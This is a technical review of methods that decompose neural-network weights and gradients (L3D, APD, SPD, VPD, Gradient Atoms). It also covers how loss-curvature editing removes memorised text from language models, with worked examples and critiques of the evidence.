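In the superposition network, the change mainly affected the output for the matching feature and had small effects on features that interfered with it. A large enough step turned the matching feature off completely.

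The squaring network is a harder test because its outputs are nonlinear functions of its inputs. A step along one component again mainly changed the matching output. Larger steps began to affect the other outputs too, but much less. Moving the weights along two components at once changed the two matching outputs mostly independently.

The L3D paper suggests fine-tuning a model only along selected components, such as those involved in sycophancy or refusal, but does not test this. It reports no experiments that change the weights of real models, so the evidence that L3D's components can control behaviour comes only from toy models.

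### A language model and an image classifier

Chrisman and colleagues also tested TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories. They learned 100 components for one of its attention blocks from 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each, with a reconstruction error of 40%. To interpret a component, they looked at the tokens whose coefficients, averaged over ten references, were largest, and at the next-word predictions that changed fastest along the component.

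One component's top examples all ended in "Thank", where the next word is usually "you". Another's ended in "Once upon". A third responded to unfinished phrases such as "looked at each" and "shook his".

Chrisman and colleagues call the ten components they display "cherry-picked". They also list the others, and judge that most represent a recognisable computation, such as completing a common phrase or applying a grammar rule. But they had no independent raters and no random groups for comparison. Top examples can also be misleading. One of the ten displayed components was active on 41% of inputs, so five examples are little evidence of its role.

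They also learned 100 components for a block of MobileNet-v3-small, an image classifier. The reconstruction error was lower, at 23%, but many of the components were harder to interpret. Some responded to animal faces, colours or backgrounds, and 40% were dead, meaning L3D never used them. They ran both tests with little computing power and almost no tuning, so the results show that L3D can run on real models but don't establish how well it could work.

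### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

L3D's components describe gradients and need not resemble the model's weights. A component has length one and an arbitrary sign, so it has no natural size, and removing it has no fixed meaning. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, had already introduced a method that divides the weights themselves. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) learns components $P_1,\dots,P_K$ that must add up to the trained parameters:

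$$\sum_{c=1}^{K} P_c = \hat\theta.$$

In practice, training penalises the squared difference between the two sides.

To find which components are active on an example, APD computes the gradient of each output with respect to the weights. The dot product of this gradient with $P_c$ estimates how much the output would change without component $c$. APD keeps the components with the largest estimates across a batch, runs the model using only their sum, and trains them to reproduce the original output. Another penalty pushes the active components toward low rank.

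Braun and colleagues tested APD on the superposition network and on a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The components had average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996 with the correct weight vectors, but were only 89% and 94% as long. Singular value decomposition could not have found components for all five features in the smaller network, because it gives at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

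They then trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, each of which takes one input x and returns x + max(0, x). APD found a component for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. To check that the components worked separately, they removed half of them at a time. The error rose only slightly when they kept the components for the active inputs, and much more when they removed those components. But some components also computed part of a second function.

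APD worked less well when the neurons were split between two layers. The components spanned both layers, as they should, but more of them combined two functions.

APD also takes a lot of memory because each component is as large as the model. Researchers must choose in advance how many components to keep, and a poor choice can produce the wrong components. These problems prevented researchers from applying APD to a language model.

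### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each subcomponent responds to an input pattern $V_c$ and produces an output pattern $U_c$, like the K-FAC directions described earlier. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. As in APD, training penalises any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights. Researchers can later combine subcomponents that are usually active together, including across layers.

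SPD replaces gradient estimates with a test of what it can remove. For each example, a small network predicts every subcomponent's causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

SPD always keeps a subcomponent with an importance of 1 in full, but multiplies one with an importance of 0 by a random number between 0 and 1. Training requires the output to stay the same under these random masks and penalises high importance values. A subcomponent should therefore count as inactive only if SPD can remove any part of it without changing the output, whichever other inactive subcomponents it also removes.

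On the two superposition networks, SPD's subcomponents had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the correct vectors and were within about 1% of the correct length. SPD also worked on versions of these networks with an extra identity matrix, using only as many subcomponents for that matrix as its rank. APD failed to find the correct components in these versions.

APD and SPD divided the weights of the network with 100 functions differently. APD split both the input and output matrices into about 100 components. SPD also split the input matrix into 100, but treated the output matrix as a single rank-50 component that the network uses for every function. Bushnaq and colleagues did not know in advance which answer was right. They think APD's split was wrong because APD used a poor value for the number of active components, and cite as evidence that SPD matched the original network's calculations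 more closely.

SPD has its own settings, however. When causal importance was penalised too heavily, SPD also split the output matrix into roughly one part per function. In later work, this mostly disappeared after masks were prevented from becoming negative. So a component can result from the settings or the software, and researchers studying a real model would have no known answer to check it against.

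### SPD in small transformers

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD so that a token's importance could depend on the surrounding text. They tested it on a two-layer transformer that had learned to copy the token after an earlier marker, and recovered the expected two-step induction circuit. Each query and key matrix needed only one subcomponent, while the upper layer's value matrix needed 11 because it carried the identity of the copied token.

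They then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first multilayer perceptron were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one was active only on "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original model made his sport much less likely but had little effect on the other sentence. After they suppressed the "Woods" direction, the model could still name Tiger Woods as a famous golfer.

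When SPD is run on only two sentences, it can find a new way to produce the right answers using parts of the model that aren't needed for either sentence. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time.

### Adversarial decomposition of a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a leftover matrix in each layer so that the parts sum exactly to the original weights. This matrix has a causal importance of zero, and training keeps it small.

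VPD uses random masks, as SPD does, but also searches for the masks that do the most damage. The search can change only what the importance values allow. If it finds a harmful combination of subcomponents labeled unimportant, training must change the subcomponents or their importance values. This prevents VPD from labeling two subcomponents unimportant just because their effects cancel when both are present.

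The researchers decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to and from vectors. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 were ever meaningfully active. On average, 205 were active at each position in a text.

The table shows the model's loss after different changes to the weights. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model needed to reach the same loss. All rows except the first leave out the leftover matrices.

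| Weights used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |

The subcomponents reproduce the weights well, but using only the active ones loses much of what the model learned in the later part of training. The result is worse under deliberate attack, where the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness may not be desirable, because an attacker can combine many tiny effects that would not matter in practice, but they say their decomposition is less robust than they would like.

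VPD appears to be less sensitive than NPEFF to the number of components allowed. In runs with half to four times the original capacity, it always used about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents, counting those active at least once per million tokens.

In one test, the model had to continue "The princess lost" and gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents were enough to raise this to 0.895. They seemed to form a simple circuit in which four carried the information that the subject was female and two detected the verb. But when the researchers searched for harmful combinations of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443 under the same test. A small set can therefore produce an answer without accounting for everything that affects it.

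They also changed one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. This worked, but fine-tuning a small add-on module with 947 examples gave better results with fewer side effects. With ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the manual edit near the emoticon but more elsewhere. They chose this task because the model had subcomponents that mainly handled emoticons, so it is a favourable case for the method.

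### Whether local gradients predict large weight changes

L3D and APD both use gradients at the trained parameters, which describe the effect of small changes. Removing a component is usually a large change, so the gradient can be misleading, especially where the model's response levels off.

Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens, and one scores 6 higher than the other. The softmax gives the higher-scoring token a weight of 0.998. If a component is responsible for the whole difference in scores, removing it lowers the weight to 0.5. But the slope at the current score is only about 0.0025, so the gradient gives an estimated fall of 0.015, when the true fall is more than 30 times as large.

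Bushnaq and colleagues say saturated attention is a reason to distrust gradient estimates, although they still use gradients to trace how information moves between subcomponents. In their work on SPD, they cite earlier evidence that these estimates are often poor measures of causal importance. Their own comparison of SPD with APD does not isolate this problem, because SPD replaced the gradients but also changed the form of the components and stopped fixing the number of active ones. Any of these changes could explain why SPD did better.

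Chrisman and colleagues rely more heavily on local gradients. Most of their toy networks are close to linear, so gradients should work well there. The squaring network provides better evidence, and NPEFF's experiments showed that components based on local sensitivity can still work after a sizeable change to a real model's weights. In both cases, the component mainly affected the expected examples, which is a weaker requirement than predicting the size of the effect.

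The L3D paper speculates that local gradients work because large models have more parameters than they need, which leaves room to change parameters without disturbing other computations. This might no longer be true if a future training method packed computations more tightly. The paper also suggests that random references may average out some of the irregularities in the loss, but L3D measures the model's derivatives at the same point whichever reference it uses.

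The problem is less serious for influence estimates, because removing one of millions of training examples should usually change the parameters much less than removing a component does.

### Applying the components to training examples

L3D's gradients, like NPEFF's matrices, measure sensitivity because they use a reference output in place of the correct label. Replacing the reference with the label would make them ordinary training-loss gradients. Gradient Atoms, a later method, learns components from training-loss gradients and also tests the components by changing the weights. A drawback of using these gradients is that examples the model already fits well have little effect on the components.

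L3D also ignores curvature. A small part of a gradient can account for most of its influence, as in the earlier example with one curved and one flat direction, so the part that L3D fails to reconstruct could be the most important.

Methods that split the weights have a different limitation because they divide the finished model, which includes its random initial weights as well as everything it learned. A high causal importance shows that the model uses a subcomponent on an example, but not that the example helped create it. The model may have learned the subcomponent from thousands of other texts.

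Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that would explain nothing about how a model works, even though it would look ideal for data attribution. Each training example has its own component, which produces the correct output for that example alone, and one more component makes them all sum to the original weights. Exactly one component is then active on each example, and the outputs match perfectly, but the components are only a lookup table. Removing different combinations of inactive components would reveal this, because the remaining components for other examples would interfere with the output.

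They also propose using the subcomponents to interpret training updates. If $\nabla_W L$ is an example's training-loss gradient for a weight matrix, its dot product with a subcomponent is

$$U_c^\top\,(\nabla_W L)\,V_c.$$

This is the rate at which the loss would change if the subcomponent became stronger. Training on the example would tend to strengthen the subcomponent if the value is negative and weaken it if the value is positive. The calculation would link individual training examples to already interpreted parts of the model, but researchers have not tested it.

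It could still miss important changes. Suppose a subcomponent has input pattern $(1,0)$ and output pattern $(1,0)$, and a training example has input $(0,1)$ but needs the same output. With rows for outputs and columns for inputs, the two matrices are

$$U_cV_c^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad -\nabla_W L = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their dot product is zero, so the calculation would show no effect on the subcomponent. But the update teaches the model to produce the same output for a new input, which is a natural way to extend an existing ability.

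The subcomponents also cover very little of parameter space. The decomposed matrices contain about 28 million weights, but the 10,000 active subcomponents span at most 10,000 directions, or less than 0.04% of the total. Real gradients are not random, so much more than 0.04% of a gradient may lie in these directions. Researchers would need to measure how much of each gradient lies outside their span before using the subcomponents to describe what an example taught the model.

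Another proposal is to decompose only the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. That would leave out everything the model learned before fine-tuning. The components would describe the combined effect of the fine-tuning data, so researchers would still need per-example gradients or retraining to divide that effect among the examples.

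## Memorised data and the curvature spectrum of a language model

Flat directions get the most weight in an undamped influence score, and truncated estimates leave them out, so their role in the model matters. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that language and image models rely on these directions to reproduce memorised training data. Deleting the low-curvature parts of a few weight matrices stopped a language model from reciting most of the passages it had memorised, but the model still did well on tests of logical reasoning.

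### One memorised example and the average over many

This result seems to contradict earlier research, which linked memorised examples to high curvature. A model that has memorised a passage word for word may depend on precise weight values to reproduce it, so a small change to those weights can greatly raise the loss on that passage.

The two findings are compatible because the earlier research looked at the loss on one example, while Merullo and colleagues looked at the average over many. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 training examples. Each has a private direction, along which its own loss has curvature 10 and the loss on every other example has curvature 0. All the examples also use one shared direction, along which each has curvature 1. The average curvatures are

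$$\text{private: } \frac{10 + 999 \times 0}{1000} = 0.01, \qquad \text{shared: } \frac{1000 \times 1}{1000} = 1.$$

The private direction is ten times as curved as the shared one for a single example, but only one hundredth as curved when curvature is averaged over examples.

Averaging over examples only dilutes the curvature of each example's sharp directions. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions "largely cancel" in the average, but they can't cancel because the Fisher matrix has no negative curvature. The more examples share a direction, the less its curvature is diluted. If 50 of the 1,000 examples shared one of these sharp directions, its average curvature would be 0.5. A passage that appears in many documents should therefore lie in more curved directions than one that appears once.

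K-FAC can make private directions look even flatter, because it multiplies the average squared activation by the average squared output gradient. If only one example in 1,000 has a certain input pattern, and only that example has a certain output pattern, K-FAC divides by 1,000 twice instead of once. It would then estimate a curvature of 0.00001 where EK-FAC would give the correct value, 0.01. This is an extreme case of K-FAC's independence assumption failing, and *Steering by Influence* also criticises that assumption. Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC, but mainly to rank directions, and this error only moves private directions further toward the flat end of the ranking.

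### Curvature around an input

Some earlier research measured the curvature of the loss with respect to an image's pixels instead of the model's weights. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, kept the weights fixed and added small random perturbations to each training image. They recorded how much the gradient with respect to the pixels changed, and averaged the squared change over all the epochs of training.

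Their scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an established measure of memorisation on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. Computing the scores took one training run, compared with thousands for the established measure. When they trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the most curved loss belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels, which a network can fit only through memorisation.

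Goodfire's summary of the research Merullo and colleagues did there, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, cites this work as evidence about changes to the weights. In a footnote to the paper itself, Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the curvature was with respect to inputs, but consider the difference unimportant. The two kinds of curvature are related because a network's first layer computes $s = Wx$, so changing either the weights or the input changes $s$, and a loss that is sharply curved in $s$ will often be sharply curved in both. But curvature around an image gives no direction in parameter space, so it can identify a memorised image without showing which weights the model uses to remember it. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) also measures curvature with respect to the data, for models that generate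 images. It subtracts the curvature of a less-trained model to remove the part that comes from the ordinary structure of the data.

Garg and colleagues also found that the average curvature around training images rose at first and then fell as the network overfitted. Once a network gives an answer almost all the probability, small changes to the image or the weights barely affect its output. Fisher curvature in the weights therefore shrinks too, so a thoroughly memorised example can have low curvature even when measured alone, although a larger change to the weights would still make the network lose the memorised answer. This is another possible reason why memorised data depend on flat directions, and Merullo and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish it from dilution.

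### Splitting a weight matrix by curvature

Merullo and colleagues mainly studied OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. They estimated the K-FAC matrices $A$ and $S$ for its multilayer perceptrons from about 20 million tokens of that data. As before, $u_i$ and $w_j$ are the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, and $\alpha_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are their eigenvalues. The directions $w_j u_i^\top$ form a complete set of perpendicular axes, so any weight matrix is a sum of parts along them:

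$$W = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, w_j u_i^\top, \qquad c_{ij} = w_j^\top W u_i.$$

The coefficient $c_{ij}$ is the amount of the trained matrix that lies along each direction, and $\alpha_i\sigma_j$ is the curvature there. The edit removes the parts with low curvature:

1. Compute $\alpha_i\sigma_j$ for every pair of eigenvectors. The sum over all pairs is the total curvature mass.
2. Sort the pairs from most to least curved.
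3. Keep pairs in this order until they hold a chosen share $\rho$ of the total mass.
4. Set $c_{ij}$ to zero for all the other pairs and rebuild the matrix.

For example, if $A$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1 and $S$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four pairs have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. With $\rho = 60\%$, the edit keeps only the pair with curvature 36, because it holds 72% of the mass. With $\rho = 75\%$, it also keeps the pair with curvature 9.

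The choice of pairs ignores the size of the coefficients. Near a minimum, deleting the part for pair $(i, j)$ raises the average loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\alpha_i\sigma_j c_{ij}^2$. Deleting a flat direction with a large coefficient can therefore raise the loss more than deleting a curved one with a small coefficient, but the edit removes the flat one first.

In OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up matrices, which read the input to each multilayer perceptron, in layers 23, 24 and 25. They kept 60% of the curvature mass and did not change the output matrix. They needed examples of memorised text to choose the layers and the value of $\rho$, but not to estimate the curvature.

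### Which directions respond to memorised text

To find memorised passages, Merullo and colleagues gave the model 64 tokens from a training document and checked whether it predicted the next 48 exactly. They removed near-duplicates and kept 1,000 passages, half for choosing settings and half for testing. This method also counts some predictable text as memorised, such as one passage they show that lists numbers rising in steps of ten, which a model could largely continue without having seen it.

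Before editing the model, they compared its activations on memorised and ordinary text. At the input to layer 22's multilayer perceptron, activations along the flattest 50% of eigenvectors were 23.1% stronger on average for memorised text. Along the most curved 10%, they were 26% stronger for ordinary text. The differences for the bands in between fell in order between these two extremes. They repeated the comparison with the weight matrix's singular vectors, which depend only on the weights, and did not find such a consistent order.

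These differences are modest. The comparison also covers only the input patterns $u_i$, not the output gradients, so it can't show that the model needs the flat directions to recite a passage. Removing those directions is a more direct test.

### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model forgets a given set of passages. They also tried using SVD to delete the directions along which a weight matrix has its smallest singular values. They tested the methods on the memorised passages and on famous historical quotations that none of the methods had used. For each quotation, they asked the model for the last eight tokens.

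The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, then for a 1-billion-parameter version. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Passages recited exactly (%) | Quotations recited exactly (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9 / 98.5 | 99.9 / 98.5 | 19.0 / 23.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 / 3.0 | 60.0 / 57.0 | 23.6 / 25.4 |
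| K-FAC edit | 3.4 / 2.8 | 16.1 / 27.7 | 22.8 / 26.5 |
| SVD edit | 3.0 / 3.2 | 17.5 / 39.6 | 22.5 / 26.9 |

All three methods suppressed most of the memorised passages. The K-FAC edit also suppressed most of the quotations, while BalancedSubnet left more than half of them intact. This suggests that different memorised texts depend on the same region of the curvature spectrum, though perhaps on different directions within it.

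The K-FAC edit's advantage over BalancedSubnet is less clear for ordinary text. It gave a lower perplexity in the larger model but a higher one in the smaller model. In the larger model, it also changed the ranking of likely next tokens more than BalancedSubnet did. However, when given the start of a memorised passage, BalancedSubnet often produced nonsense, such as the word "measure" repeated many times, while the K-FAC edit usually produced readable text.

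The SVD results are a bigger problem for the claim about curvature. SVD does not use curvature, yet in the larger model it suppressed almost as many quotations as the K-FAC edit, with slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest singular vectors may happen to align with the most curved directions, but did not test this. The K-FAC edit had a clearer advantage in the smaller model.

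The edit does not erase all the memorised text. When the researchers perturbed the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also expect that further training could bring some memories back. In the examples they show, the edited 7-billion-parameter model still continued the opening of the US Constitution correctly, but it changed the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, adding that Privet Drive was in London. Dilution could explain the difference if the Constitution appears in more training documents, but two prompts are little evidence.

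### Images with random labels

Image classifiers provide a cleaner test because researchers can decide what the model has to memorise. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet, giving 10% of the images random labels. The model could learn these labels only by memorising the images.

They then edited the multilayer perceptrons in the first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature mass.

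| Result (%) | No edit | K-FAC edit | SVD edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels reproduced | 81.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct labels for the same images | 10.5 | 66.5 | 58.9 |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0 | 71.7 | 67.8 |

After the edit, the model classified most of the mislabelled images correctly, although training had taught it the wrong answers. It seems to have learned general features that would have given the right label, but memorised information overrode them. Accuracy on new images also rose, so the deleted parts were harming its general performance. SVD removed just as much memorisation but restored fewer correct labels. This difference is stronger evidence for using curvature than the OLMo-2 7B results are.

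Activations on memorised and ordinary images generally differed more sharply between the curved and flat directions in models trained with more weight decay.

### Training a model along flat directions

Merullo and colleagues did not compare their edit with deleting an equal number of random or highly curved directions. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, made a similar comparison while training models to forget chosen texts. They used K-FAC to find directions with low curvature on the data they wanted to preserve, and changed the weights only along those directions.

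In one test, Xiao and colleagues trained a model to forget facts about fictional authors by changing it along low-curvature, high-curvature or random sets of directions, each with the same number of dimensions. Changes along the low-curvature directions made the model forget more. With the largest training steps, changes along the other two sets damaged its general performance and still produced less forgetting.

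They also trained a model to forget a set of books. Its score for reciting them fell from 99.7 to 11.6, compared with 14.2 for a model retrained without the books. Its score for knowledge it should have kept fell from 69.1 to 55.8, while the retrained model scored 68.6. Forgetting along flat directions therefore had side effects, but ordinary fine-tuning did worse on both measures, scoring 23.3 and 46.8.

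Flat directions can also hold new information. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) edits facts in language models using only updates along low-curvature K-FAC directions, and reports that scores on tests of other abilities fell by less than 1% on average. Both experiments show that updates along flat directions can change specific behaviour with limited effects elsewhere. They do not show that the original training stored its memories in those directions, because both methods make new changes to the weights instead of removing parts of the trained weights.

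### Arithmetic, facts and reasoning

The K-FAC edit also affected abilities other than recitation. The table shows the accuracy of OLMo-2 7B on some of the tests, in percent.

| Test | No edit | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
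| Science questions with a relevant fact | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |

The edit harmed arithmetic most. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by a similar amount but harmed arithmetic much less, so the harm to arithmetic was probably not just due to general damage to the model.

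The edited model also answered fewer factual questions from memory, but did nearly as well as before when given a source containing the answer. Logical reasoning mostly survived and sometimes improved, but accuracy on an object-counting test fell from 62.4% to 39.6%.

Rare facts seemed more fragile. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city changed by only a few percentage points. This is what we would expect from dilution, since a direction that supports a common fact should affect more training examples and have a higher average curvature. But the researchers ranked facts by a rough proxy for frequency, taken from a different model with different training data.

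These results suggest that low average curvature is a sign of rare use, and recalling memorised text is only one kind of rare use. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that few texts require. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, so a flat direction alone is not evidence of memorisation.

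### What this means for influence scores

Merullo and colleagues did not calculate influence scores, but the influence formula gives more weight to directions with lower curvature, because it divides each direction's term by its average curvature plus the damping. Without damping, the weight is $1/0.01 = 100$ for the private direction in the earlier example and $1/1 = 1$ for the shared direction.

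Suppose a query's gradient is $(1, 1)$, where the first component is along one private direction and the second is along the shared direction. Training text A is the memorised passage that uses this private direction. Its gradient is only $(0.1, 0.1)$ because the model already fits it well. Text B is about a similar topic and has gradient $(0, 2)$. The table gives their scores as $-I$, so a higher score means the text helps the query more.

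| Treatment of curvature | Private weight | Shared weight | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damping | 100 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| Damping 0.01 | 50 | 0.99 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Damping 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Damping 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Truncation, keeping only the shared direction | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The memorised passage seems to be the more important source when there is little or no damping, but text B seems more important with damping of 0.1 or with truncation. The model and the gradients are the same in every row, so how much memorisation appears in the scores depends largely on how flat directions are treated.

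When damping is set from the average curvature, a direction that neither text nor the query uses can change the ranking. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. For the 1,000 private directions and the shared one, this gives damping of about 0.001, and A ranks first. If the layer had one more direction with curvature 1,000, the damping would rise to about 0.1 and B would rank first.

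Schioppa and colleagues' search for mislabelled digits offers some support for this argument. The ten flattest directions worked better than the ten most curved, but this advantage did not hold with 100 directions.

The K-FAC error described above matters most when the damping is small. If K-FAC estimates a private direction's curvature as 0.00001 instead of 0.01, the direction's undamped weight is 100,000 instead of 100. With damping of 0.1, the weight is 10.0 instead of 9.1.

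Reducing the damping would not make the score an accurate measure of memorisation, because the influence function still assumes that small changes predict large ones. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and only one training example uses a certain private direction. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, the example's gradient is proportional to $1-p$ and its curvature to $p(1-p)$. Without damping, the predicted rise in its loss after removing it from training is

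$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. If the model would otherwise have given each answer a probability of 0.5, the true rise is 0.68, nearly 70 times as large. The more completely a model has memorised the example, the larger this underestimate becomes.

Researchers also cannot use average curvature to match each private direction to its example. All 1,000 private directions have the same average curvature, so the eigenvectors that span them are not unique, and each eigenvector can mix the directions of many examples. Curvature can separate the private directions as a group from the shared one, but researchers would need the per-example gradients to tell the private directions apart.

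## Gradient Atoms: sparse coding of a fine-tuning set

Average curvature can't match each memorised direction to its training example, but per-example gradients might. Gradient Atoms, a method introduced in March 2026, rescales the gradient of every document in a fine-tuning set by curvature, as an influence function does. It then uses sparse dictionary learning to find directions, called atoms, that groups of documents share.

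Most attribution methods score every training document against a query. Gradient Atoms does not need a query, so it can reveal behaviours that nobody thought to ask about. It also uses the training loss on the training documents. This brings it closer to influence than NPEFF and L3D, whose components measure only sensitivity.

### From documents to atoms

The researcher tested the method on Gemma-3 4B IT, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ is added to $W$. The adapters covered the query and value matrices in the attention layers and had 2.2 million parameters in total.

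The method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the training loss on each of the 5,000 documents, with respect to the adapter's parameters.
2. Project each gradient onto EK-FAC eigenvectors, which reduces it to 6,800 numbers.
3. Divide each number by the square root of the curvature along its eigenvector.
4. Scale the resulting vector to length one.
5. Use sparse dictionary learning to find 500 atoms, so that a combination of a few atoms approximates each vector.
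6. Give each atom a coherence score, which is higher when the documents that use the atom resemble one another.
7. Convert the atoms back into directions in the adapter's weights, to test how they affect the model.

Computing the gradients took 170 seconds on eight A100 GPUs, and the whole analysis took about 25 minutes. The amount of compute does not grow with the number of behaviours a researcher wants to study. But these times are for an adapter that is tiny compared with the full model and for 5,000 documents, a small fraction of a pretraining dataset.

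The atoms can describe only the part of each gradient that the projection keeps. Its 6,800 dimensions are about 0.3% of the adapter's parameter space, and 500 atoms span at most 500 of them. The atoms don't cover the frozen weights, which include those of the multilayer perceptrons.

### How atoms divide an influence score

The atoms split an influence score into parts. This is a derivation from the steps above, not an experimental result.

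Let $v_1,\dots,v_r$ be the eigenvectors that the projection keeps, with curvatures $\lambda_k$ and damping $\lambda$. After step 3, a document $z$ has the vector

$$x_z = \left(\frac{v_1\cdot g_z}{\sqrt{\lambda_1+\lambda}},\ \dots,\ \frac{v_r\cdot g_z}{\sqrt{\lambda_r+\lambda}}\right).$$

The dot product of two such vectors is

$$x_z\cdot x_q = \sum_{k=1}^{r}\frac{(v_k\cdot g_z)(v_k\cdot g_q)}{\lambda_k+\lambda} = -I_r(z,q),$$

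where $I_r$ is the damped influence within the retained directions. As before, a positive value of $-I_r$ means that $z$ helps $q$. The vectors have the same form as the influence embeddings that Wang, Adebayo and colleagues clustered, apart from the damping.

Step 4 replaces $x_z$ with $u_z = x_z/\|x_z\|$. The dot product is then a cosine:

$$u_z\cdot u_q = \frac{-I_r(z,q)}{\|x_z\|\,\|x_q\|}.$$

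It lies between $-1$ and 1 and no longer depends on the size of either gradient. If the software stores the two gradients' lengths, multiplying by them recovers the influence.

Dictionary learning approximates each vector by $u_z \approx \sum_k c_{zk}\,d_k$, where $d_k$ is an atom and $c_{zk}$ is the document's coefficient for it. If the atoms are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of length one, and the approximation is exact, then

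$$u_z\cdot u_q = \sum_k c_{zk}\,c_{qk}.$$

Each term is one atom's contribution to the score. Suppose a training document has coefficients $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and a query has coefficients $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Their score is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, all of it from atom one. Atom two is part of the training document's gradient but adds nothing to the score, because the query's coefficient for it is zero. If the query's first coefficient were $-0.6$, the score would be $-0.48$, and the document would harm the query through atom one.

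This description is more detailed than a single influence score. A document with coefficients $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$ would also have a score of 0.48 with the query, but all of its influence would come through atom three.

### Where the division is inexact

Dictionary learning does not require atoms to be perpendicular. When they overlap, the score also includes terms for pairs of different atoms:

$$u_z\cdot u_q \approx \sum_{j,k} c_{zj}\,c_{qk}\,(d_j\cdot d_k).$$

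Suppose atoms two and three have a dot product of 0.5, and both are perpendicular to atom one. This overlap adds $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.24$ to the score between the first document and the query, raising it to 0.72, so a third of the score can't be attributed to any single atom.

The part of each vector that the atoms fail to reproduce can also affect the score. If it accounts for half of each vector's squared length, the two missing parts could raise or lower the score by up to 0.5. A list of shared atoms would then explain the influence poorly, even if every atom were easy to interpret.

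The sparsity penalty also shrinks the coefficients. With orthonormal atoms and a factor of one half in front of the squared error, a penalty of $\beta$ moves every coefficient toward zero by $\beta$ and sets any that would change sign to zero. The analysis of the 5,000 documents used a penalty of 0.1. In the example, this would change the coefficients to $(0.7, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 0.7)$, and the part of the score through atom one would fall from 0.48 to 0.35. Researchers could correct the shrinkage by using the penalty to choose the active atoms, then refitting their coefficients without it.

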